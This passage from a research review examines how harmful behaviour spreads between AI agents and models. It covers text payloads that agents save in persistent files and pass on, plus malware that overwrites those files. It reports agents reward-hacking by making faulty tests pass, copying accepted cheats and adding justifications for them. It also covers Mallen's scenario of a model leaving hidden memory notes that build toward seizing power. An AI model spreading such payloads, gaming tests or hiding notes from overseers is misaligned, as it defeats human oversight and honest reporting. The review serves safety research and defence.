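Newly infected agents in the chain chose where to save an action payload. Most put it in SOUL.md, which they would see again at every start. The others put it in ordinary files, which an agent sees only if it opens them. This made a considerable difference at the next meeting:

| Where the payload was | Share of infected agents | Partner infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Partner did not take it up |
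|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

As the last two columns show, most of the gap arose because agents with the payload outside SOUL.md usually overlooked it or dismissed it on waking. When they did properly bring it up, the partner became infected about 55% of the time, compared with 71% when the payload was in SOUL.md. The agents chose the location themselves, so those that used other files may have been less interested in the payload from the start. Even so, the result fits what Zhang and colleagues found about persistent files in AgentWorm.

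#### Failure on a social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had six agents fill it with posts. To spread there, a payload had to get from a post into the files of an agent that read it, survive a wipe of that agent's context, and reappear in a new post that could infect another agent.

The researchers ran extensive selection on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. They found posts that infected the first reader, but none whose reposts infected a second. This held even for a harmless payload and for agents with an empty SOUL.md. Readers distrusted posts more than direct messages and had many other posts to look at. An infected agent also tended to rewrite the payload in the style of whatever else it had been reading, and the diluted version no longer worked.

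They had some success only when they added conventional malware, a script that overwrote the reading agent's SOUL.md with an infected one. This combination spread from one agent to the next about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and did not work on Haiku. The imitation network was small and its posts were unusually alike, but the researchers think spreading would be harder on the real one. They also searched real Moltbook posts and found attempts but no lasting spread between agents.

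### The effect of a short warning

The simplest defence in the study was also the most effective. The researchers added one paragraph to the default SOUL.md, without tuning its wording. It told the agent that self-spreading patterns of thought exist and that it should refuse any request that involves doing something and then passing the request on. With the paragraph in place, none of the four action payloads spread, and many of the warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the payload from their own files.

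A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it, so the researchers repeated the selection against Haiku agents that had the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 payloads, no payload had spread beyond one hop, and the best one made that hop about 5% of the time. A few agents carried out the requested action but refused to recruit other agents, so the payload still stopped spreading.

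The warning probably works so well because it describes clear instructions to spread, and in these experiments agents soon stopped passing on payloads that lacked them. A payload could get around the warning by making the model ignore its standing instructions altogether, or by spreading without any request to spread. The researchers' search was unlikely to find payloads of the second kind, because the model that wrote the candidates nearly always made the instruction explicit.

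The evidence is also narrower than "near-total immunity" suggests, because the selection against the warning covered only one model and four actions. A rule against doing something and passing it on would also block a lot of ordinary work, such as circulating a new procedure to a team, so the warning may interfere with work more in a real organisation than it did between idle agents in a test.

### Drift

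To test whether payloads could adapt to new surroundings, Papadopoulos and colleagues put the ideologies they had bred in the coding team into the chain. German dominance and AI supremacy infected no new agents. The whale payload spread for a few hops. American dominance, Chinese dominance and AI welfare lasted the full ten hops, but the agents at the end showed little of the original ideology when questioned.

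One cause of this drift was OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite it, so they blended the payload with its advice about being helpful and resourceful. The other cause was that each agent passed the message on in its own words, usually shorter and often closer to what agents readily accept. After enough retellings, a payload about American dominance became a concern for the stability of the computer system the agents ran on. Another, about the rights of AI systems, no longer mentioned rights and described only a custom in which each mind acknowledges the next.

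The infection rate did not fall as the ideology faded. This makes sense because the chain dropped agents whose files contained nothing likely to spread, but kept those whose files no longer mentioned America and still included an intention to tell the next agent something. Selection acted on the part of the payload that got it copied, and nothing protected the rest. Whoever releases such a payload may therefore find that it still spreads but no longer serves their purpose.

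The researchers then selected payloads based on how they performed in the chain itself, rewarding them for keeping the ideology as well as for spreading. Some of the resulting payloads kept their message over many hops, though many that had looked good over two hops still lost it over ten. The main solution was word-for-word copying. Like quines, these payloads included instructions to reproduce at least part of their own text exactly. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole SOUL.md with the payload. Haiku did this less readily, so its payloads travelled in additional files that agents shared verbatim.

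All four action payloads also asked for exact copying, which largely explains their steady infection rates. Agents still altered them occasionally, so the researchers ran each payload for 20 hops to track the changes. They wiped everything except SOUL.md between meetings so they had only one text to compare. Most variants of the file-deletion payload and the payload that altered a programming tool died out, and nearly all the surviving copies were identical to the original. The cryptocurrency and script payloads accumulated lasting changes. In tests, some strains that had survived to hop 20 infected new agents more often than the original did.

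The text payloads therefore met Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in success, and they became better at spreading without anybody choosing the changes. This small demonstration took place in an artificial setting that ruled out every other route, so it provides little evidence of how quickly payloads would evolve elsewhere. But it suggests that drift can help a payload spread as well as hinder it. Some late copies of the cryptocurrency payload had acquired a passage permitting later agents to revise it.

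### Resonance, consciousness and persistence

The successful payloads shared an odd style, a mixture of science fiction and mock engineering. Whether the subject was whales or German dominance, they often included language about resonance and echoes, consciousness that must persist through memory loss, or agents as "nodes" in a network. Similar themes occur in the personas that users carry from one chatbot to another, so they might simply be what spreads well among language models.

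Papadopoulos and colleagues tested that conclusion by asking the model that had produced their candidates, Kimi K2.5, for a new batch. If the themes helped payloads spread, they should have been clearly more common after selection than before it. For the most part they weren't:

| Theme | Payloads before selection | Payloads after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
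| Protocols and procedures | 85% | 93% |
| Science-fiction nodes | 86% | 79% |
| Mock engineering | 36% | 45% |
| A coming convergence | 50% | 14% |
| Resonance, waves and echoes | 29% | 22% |

Most of the style was there from the start. Part of it came from the request, which mentioned memory wipes and a file called SOUL.md. When the researchers removed such hints, the consciousness theme fell from 96% to 53%, but mock engineering rose from 36% to 75%. Other models asked to write mind viruses produced much the same themes, except Llama 3.3, whose output mostly lacked them. Language models generally seem to associate spreading ideas with these themes, and nobody has explained why.

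Themes that come from the writer's habits can still help a payload spread, so the researchers also removed the themes from existing payloads and measured the effect. In the coding team, the payloads spread less well without them, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting a payload with its themes intact also reduced its spread somewhat, but typically by less. In the chain, removing the themes usually made the harmful ideologies spread less well too, although the American-dominance payload spread better. Removing them made no consistent difference to the action payloads.

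The researchers also looked inside two open models for a pattern of activity that distinguishes themed payloads from plain ones. When they strengthened this pattern, the models contacted other agents substantially more often. But the plain payloads may also have urged spreading less strongly, so the pattern could reflect the urging instead of the style. The themes mostly reflect the writing habits of the models that wrote the payloads. They probably help payloads spread somewhat, perhaps by making a harmful message more palatable, but payloads can spread well without them.

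### A bias that nobody mentions

The text of every mind virus in these experiments stated its aim explicitly. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied *subliminal prompting*, which is much harder to notice because the text that biases a model towards a subject is unrelated to that subject. For instance, certain three-digit numbers make a model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite.

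The researchers put one of these numbers in the first agent's standing instructions and had six agents talk in a chain. The agents mentioned the number but not the animal. The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal and compared the answers with those given after conversations about random numbers.

The bias weakened greatly along the chain but still reached the end. Averaged over ten numbers associated with lions, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did after random numbers. The ratio fell to 5 for the third agent and 2 for the sixth. The difference was statistically detectable for six of the ten animals tested at the fourth agent, and for three at the sixth. Letting messages flow in both directions changed little.

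Weckbecker and colleagues also report far larger figures, such as a 437-fold increase in the last agent. That figure is for the single most effective number, compared with no prompt at all, and in the extreme cases random numbers also raised the rate drastically. The averages compared with random numbers are a fairer measure of what the hidden association adds.

They then looked for an effect on truthfulness, which matters more than animals. In a chain of three agents, they used numbers that had been chosen for making the first agent slightly more or slightly less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. After the conversation, the average gap in accuracy between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point in the first agent and 0.4 in the third. The gap is statistically solid but tiny. Having the conversation at all lowered accuracy more,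 from 78.7% to between 70% and 75%, whichever kind of number the agents discussed.

The name "virus" therefore overstates this effect. An infected agent in the virus chain could be as contagious as the one before it, whereas this bias generally weakens as it spreads. The main experiments also used small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and relied on access to the first agent's standing instructions. The machine-learning conference ICML lists *Thought Virus* under a milder subtitle, with "viral misalignment" replaced by a reference to spreading biases. The experiment does, however, expose a gap in the warning that worked so well against mind viruses, because an agent told to look out for requests to pass something on would find nothing suspicious in a conversation about a number.

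### Cheating that spreads by example

A behaviour can also spread because agents see others go unpunished for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

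Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise.

In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty and no attacker was involved. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which accurately stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

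After that, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The difference may be exaggerated, because teams whose records stayed honest may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. When Vaid controlled the record directly, the effect was still very large, with a single accepted cheat raising the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more when they saw an accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate jumped from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less steeply, from 17% to 58%.

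#### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat might spread because it shows agents that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to cheat. Vaid separated the two by showing agents identical code with different labels. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labeled as accepted in the record, so the signal that cheating is allowed matters. Adding one line to say an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

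But 68% is still a lot of copying for a cheat explicitly disavowed in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided which code to accept and let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. For an agent whose correct solutions keep failing, a rejected cheat is still an example of how to pass the test, so catching cheats but leaving them visible solves only part of the problem.

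Here the agents spread a strategy rather than a text, since every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code. Retelling degraded the content of the mind viruses, but in this case the faulty test limits how much the copies can change, because a version that no longer works doesn't get the "accepted" label that makes a cheat most likely to spread.

The habit carried over less often when context was lost. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a second problem with an empty record 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The first agent mostly did not write down whatever it had learned about cheating in a form that influenced its successor.

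#### Larger networks, and warnings from colleagues

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, another 64 submitted honest code, and the record did not label any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

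Contagion is the most natural explanation, but seeing honest colleagues fail also encouraged cheating. 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none did when the record was empty. On the second problem that Vaid gave these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a planted cheat that spreads widely on one problem can evidently fail to spread at all on another.

Honest agents could slow the spread by posting a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule. Warnings worked much better before the record showed the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted. In the unlabelled case with one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The same kind of message had almost no effect as a note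 in the record.

These results look worse than those for the warning against mind viruses, which worked almost every time, but the two warnings were used in different situations. The mind-virus warning was in each agent's standing instructions before the agent encountered the payload, and it described a request that looks suspicious once someone has pointed it out. An agent warned by a colleague about a cheat has to weigh that warning against a record showing that the system approved the cheat.

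#### Which models copy

Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But not all of Anthropic's models resist this kind of contagion. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite order of susceptibility with other models and other cheats. They trained small open models to rig the program that runs the tests, then gave samples of the resulting code to 14 models as reference material. With ten samples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the more contagious of two cheats 85% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less than 1% of the time.

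GPT-5.5 resisted the cheat at first, but when its own code failed and the researchers let it try again with the error messages, it adopted the cheat in 15% to 25% of those cases. The cheat also spread between agents in different roles. A model trained to cheat as a programmer wrote plans that recommended cheating, and agents that had never seen the cheating code carried out some of those plans.

Hu and colleagues also removed the original cheater and let later agents learn only from one another. Over the full set of problems, cheats generally became rarer with each hop, diluted by honest solutions. On hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains, and among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents one cheat became more common the further it spread from its source. As agents rewrote the code, they added comments arguing that the cheat was legitimate, and these justifications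 became more frequent and more persuasive.

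## What spreads through people and training data?

A payload can pass between AI agents in minutes. Two slower loops involve people. In the first, a chatbot writes something that moves its user to post it, and readers paste the post into their own chatbots. In the second, a developer collects published model output as training data, and that output shapes what the next model writes.

### Personas that users carry between chatbots

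The main account of the first loop is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It describes chatbot characters that Lopez calls Spiral Personas. These characters claim to be conscious, constantly bring up spirals and recursion, and encourage their users to publish on their behalf.

A typical case began in April 2025, when a Reddit user reported having "awakened" ChatGPT. By May the user was posting manifestos that the chatbot had written, and in June the pair started a project. Many projects produced *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others produced *spores*, files that describe a particular persona so that a user can revive it in a new chat or on another company's model. Some users said they wanted their manifestos to enter the training data of future models. By July some accounts posted almost nothing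 but the chatbot's text, and users copied messages back and forth so that their personas could talk to each other.

A seed therefore needs two hosts. A chatbot has to take on the persona, and a person has to decide to post the result.

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model with which most cases had started. OpenAI brought it back within days after users campaigned for it. Lopez also tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half of them produced the right sort of persona.

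Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis, and calls it parasitic when it harms the user. A parasite in this sense needs no intentions, and she thinks the behaviour most likely emerged mostly without a deliberate plan. She thinks most cases are parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs, although psychosis is uncommon and many cases seem benign.

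Lopez's claim about harm is the weakest part of her account. One commenter asked what data supported it, quoting the post as saying that most cases are "clearly" parasitic. The post now says they seem parasitic to her. Another suggested that people who publish on behalf of what they take to be a fellow mind are being altruistic, even if misguided. Lopez replied that she had said little about individual users' delusions to avoid exposing people to hostile attention. That is a decent reason, but it means readers can't check how many users were harmed.

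#### Sycophancy, role-play or the user's own interests?

A model trained to please its users may agree with a mystical idea and elaborate on it until both sides are talking about little else. Many people blamed the surge in such conversations on a notoriously sycophantic update to GPT-4o in late April 2025. Lopez points out that the surge began weeks earlier and suspects an update of 27 March. Given this timing, the April update did not start the surge, but sycophancy may still have done so, since the March update could also have made the model more agreeable.

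Role-play would explain why seeds work, because language models continue whatever character the conversation suggests, and a paragraph of description is often enough to suggest one. Lopez found some personas that opposed the Spiral, and they seemed to mirror users who opposed it.

The users had their own motives, and many wanted to bring out "emergent" behaviour and show it off. Lopez lists mental illness, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she also found cases among people of all backgrounds.

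These explanations are compatible with each other and with the replicator explanation. Sycophancy and role-play concern how a persona arises, and users' interests concern why anyone posts it. The replicator explanation adds that personas whose text encourages posting become more common than others. Testing this would require comparing how often people copy different seeds, which Lopez did not do. Her search of public posts could hardly have revealed these rates, because it could find only users who posted. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas similarly complains that talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what the comparison predicts.

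Cases rose and fell with changes to GPT-4o, which shows that the model mattered. How much copying took place is less clear. Users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes arose independently in most cases. Other findings also suggest independent origins. Anthropic's Claude 4 models tended towards similar spiritual themes, and one commenter noted that they were probably trained before the surge. The models that wrote mind viruses for Papadopoulos and colleagues also tended towards such themes from the start. Two personas can therefore resemble each other because they come from similar models, even if neither user has seen the other's posts.

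### Words that people pick up from models

The evidence is better for the spread of single words. ChatGPT used to overuse a few, such as "delve", and researchers can count how often people say them in recordings from before and after its release in November 2022. Speech is more informative than writing here because a writer can paste in a word without adopting it.

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted speech. They estimated how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release. Twelve to eighteen months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more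 common.

"Delve" then fell to 15% below its expected level. The decline began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and the public came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. People may have avoided "delve" because they recognised it as a sign of AI writing, but they were also seeing it less often because newer models used it less.

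Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, chosen at random. Three minutes after the game, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. The experiment shows that the chatbot caused this difference, but not how long it lasts.

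*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a weaker effect in another collection of unscripted speech. Many words that models overuse had become more common, but "delve" had not risen significantly. Some of the words may have been spreading already, in which case models amplified a change that people had started.

Model-edited wording is common in academic writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and that models had modified 22% of the text in computer science papers by September of that year. It also cites evidence that models' overuse of certain words comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. If so, a mild preference among raters may have become a regular pattern in the model's output, which millions of users then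 saw every day.

### How much of this text will future models read?

Many developers take training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

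The share of AI text was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central ones, which include small businesses and personal pages. These figures don't measure the share of AI text in any model's training data, because developers filter the archive and give some sources more weight. A page that a person wrote and a model polished also counts the same as one that a model wrote from scratch.

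### Model collapse

Training models on the output of earlier models can make their own output less varied. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The models first lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose something occurs with probability *q* and a model's output contains *M* independent samples. The chance that it never appears is (1 − *q*)^*M*, so a set of 1,000 samples will miss something that occurs once in 1,000 about 37% of the time. In the simplest mathematical case, the next model can learn only from that set, so anything missing is lost permanently. If each new model learns from the previous one's output in this way for long enough, a single outcome remains.

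Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model, using Wikipedia articles. For each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the same pre-trained model on text from the generation before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation continued with muddled architectural history, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

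On the real web, new text joins old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two arrangements by training series of small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data. When the researchers kept the original stories and added each generation's output to them, the models did not get worse. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the first dataset more than the value of human writing.)

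A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. Each generation adds some error, and the total depends on how quickly those additions shrink:

| Training data at each generation | Error added by generation *i* | Total error after *n* generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, same amount each time | Constant | Grows in proportion to *n* |
| Only the latest model's output, but more each time | Shrinks as 1/*i* | Grows as log *n* |
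| Original data plus the output of every generation | Shrinks as 1/*i*² | Stays below a fixed limit |

Later theory seems to contradict this result. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same line of work as showing that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, while the later proof concerns models that stop benefiting from more data, which can happen while their error stays bounded. Keeping the original data therefore prevents error from growing without limit, but it may not prevent a lasting loss of quality. In images of faces, for example, the models lost details such as glasses even when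 the original pictures stayed in the training data.

### A phrase that should not exist

Although collapse removes rare content, some rare errors persist. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but is nonsense. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s. Digitisation errors joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron microscopy" in another.

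The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate mistake, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, it had appeared in 22 papers.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving several of them snippets of the original papers to complete. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

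The phrase is rare overall, but it was GPT-3.5's most likely continuation after certain snippets. It probably survived because a model that favours likely text will keep producing it after those snippets. The faulty scans also stayed online, where they could end up in the next model's training data.

People also helped preserve the phrase. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a published paper and posted a comment in November 2022. Other investigators came to treat it as a sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. When asked about a 2024 paper containing the phrase, a spokesperson for the publisher Elsevier said the editor accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

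The tests show that models learned the phrase, but not that models put it into the papers. The first two Iranian papers are older than GPT-3, and later authors could have got the phrase from translation software or copied it from one another. The full loop, from a scan to a model to a paper to the next model, is plausible, but researchers have directly tested only the models' part of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

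Unlike a nonsense phrase, which a reader can see, a trait can spread through training data that contains no reference to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They gave one model, the teacher, a liking for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything in the wrong format, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

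In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models (the models developers start from before any further training). They offered a mathematical reason. If two models start with the same weights, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any data also tends to move it towards the teacher in other respects.

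Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which shared features matter. They trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and counted those that named the animal with higher probability than every comparison student, whose numbers came from an unbiased teacher:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Typical gain among them (percentage points) |
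|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The last row pairs Pythia models with OLMo models, and all the others use Pythia alone. Even the smallest counts were more than three times what chance would plausibly produce, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model, though sharing one makes it far stronger in this setting. That advantage disappeared when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Developers increasingly use that method to copy abilities from one model to another.

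Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lies in how often each number came up in the teacher's answers. They generated random sequences that preserved only these frequencies. In the Pythia models, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In the OLMo models they produced at most 36%, so the order of the numbers or their fit to the prompt must matter more there.

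Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a kind of training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. They found that the effect disappeared under full training. Tang and colleagues did get it under full training, so LoRA is not essential. But they used a small Pythia model and simple traits, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

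#### Ten generations of numbers

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts when this process is repeated. They trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the first model generated, then trained another fresh copy on the second model's numbers, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and to 21.1% in the tenth. Without any of this training, the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

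The bias in Thought Virus also weakened as it passed from agent to agent, but here the decline slowed after the first step. This is probably a best case, because the researchers chose two of the three lineages for how well the teacher's output got through the filter. In a separate lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its output and the trait died out.

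When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the original owl-loving model. Adding this shift to the untouched base model made it mention owls, even without the standard instructions. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that the model still has.

Through subliminal learning, a model's liking for owls can pass to another model trained on numbers the first one generated. This provides inheritance, one of Lewontin's three conditions, but the liking has no effect on how often anyone copies the numbers. The trait becomes a replicator only if it also influences what people choose to train on.

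#### Does repeated training strengthen a trait?

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such growth by repeatedly training models on text written by their predecessors. One of the seven traits tested, "bliss", consisted of effusive, mystical text in the style of the Spiral Personas. With enough data, it persisted for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger. In a set-up meant to imitate training on web documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. When they did grow, the text generally became less coherent.

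The outcome changed when the researchers used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. They always marked the latest model's answers as better, as if users kept preferring the newest version, and trained the same model further each round. Bliss and a superstitious optimism then increased from round to round. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. Traits therefore seem unlikely to grow by accident through scraped web text, but a company that keeps updating one model towards whatever its users like could strengthen a trait without meaning to.

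### Mallen's argument about memory

Self-propagating artifacts could spread faster through long-term memory than through training. Alex Mallen described this danger in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. "Misaligned" values are ones that conflict with what a model's developers intend.

Mallen argues that developers will give models memory that lasts across many tasks, because it is useful, and that a model that behaves well overall will occasionally take up an odd goal in some context and leave a note about it for later copies of itself. Goals that concern long-term influence would be especially likely to survive this way, since they would give the model a reason to pass them on. Mallen also argues that tests before release will miss the problem, because it builds up only during use.

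In Mallen's example, a model dislikes something about how its company treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally writes a prominent note in a memory that humans can't read. Over time, the notes could turn a passing complaint into a motive for taking power over the company. He concedes that the model's motives in this example might be justifiable.

The first step has largely happened, at least for individual agents, which now keep persistent files. Mallen had in mind something larger, either a memory shared by many copies of a model or regular retraining on recent events.

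There is little evidence for the second. In the closest case, OpenAI models wrote injections into their own summaries, but those summaries carried over only to the next context, not across a whole deployment.

Selection makes the third step plausible, but the experiments with mind viruses complicate it. In those experiments, harmful ideologies were harder to spread, and the urge to pass something on could persist after the goal it came with was gone. Drift might be less of an obstacle in a memory bank, because the software stores a note word for word and later copies of the model read the original. But the note would have to compete with many others that are there because they help with the work.

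The fourth step is the strongest. A developer can't test a model before release with the notes it will accumulate over months of use, and the models with a hidden preference for owls show that a model can pass a test in one setting and still carry a trait that appears in another. One reason for doubt is that training selects among behaviours much more strongly than memory does, so if training didn't produce a desire for power, memory seems less likely to do so later. This argument is weaker if the developer worked hard to suppress such goals during training and then took no precautions afterwards.

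Mallen's countermeasures rely on the model not having been badly misaligned at the start. A developer can have the original model inspect the memory for suspicious notes, or use a copy without access to the memory as a monitor, although that copy may lack the context to recognise a bad action. Developers can also repeat their tests during deployment, keep several separate memories, delete old notes and store everything as readable text. The short warning that stopped mind viruses suggests that simple measures can work against notes that openly ask for copying, but it has not been tested against a model that hides its reasons.

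Mallen called the risk speculative because there was no clear example and nobody knew what medium such values would spread through. The mind-virus experiments have since shown that text files can be the medium. But researchers wrote or bred those payloads, so there is still no example that begins with a well-behaved model. A reader asked Mallen whether humans could serve as a model's long-term memory between conversations. Users who save spores and paste them into new chats already do something like that.

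### Filtering training data and recording where it came from

Developers could try to break the second loop by removing unwanted text before training. Lopez recommends leaving out all Spiral material. A keyword filter would catch much of it, and would also catch "vegetative electron microscopy". But Snoswell and colleagues point out that such a filter would also remove articles explaining that the phrase is an error. Keyword filters also catch only errors that somebody has already found, and they would miss a preference hidden in numbers.

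Removing all AI-written text would be a broader solution, but detectors are not accurate enough to do this cleanly. Among pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any such text, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used flagged substantially more pages than their corrected estimate. A second detector caught only 15% of AI-written text in languages other than English. Researchers can correct an overall percentage for such errors, but developers can't make that correction when deciding whether to keep an individual page.

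Another option is to favour the most central websites, where AI text is less than half as common as on the least central ones, but this would exclude many of the small sites that make the web varied. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that this kind of selection can backfire. If a developer selects synthetic data by its resemblance to an incomplete set of real data, rare but genuine material is discarded and collapse speeds up. They propose that organisations build a shared reference from their separate collections without exchanging the raw data.

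Records of a text's origin, or *provenance*, avoid the guesswork of detection. Shumailov and colleagues call on developers to share information about what their models have generated, since nobody can otherwise track it at scale. For older archives, the date is a rough form of provenance, because a page saved before 2022 is very unlikely to contain much AI text. Experiments on collapse also support keeping such archives in the training data more strongly than any other remedy, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable only if the proportion of real data is high enough. But older archives contain nothing about later events, so developers will still need newer text.

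The risk of subliminal learning depends heavily on which model wrote the data and whether it shares a base with the model in training. Tang and colleagues found that even teacher models with equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. A label reading "AI-generated" would therefore not be enough. A useful record would name the model that produced the data and describe what its developers had trained it on.

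## Do leaked model weights behave like replicators?

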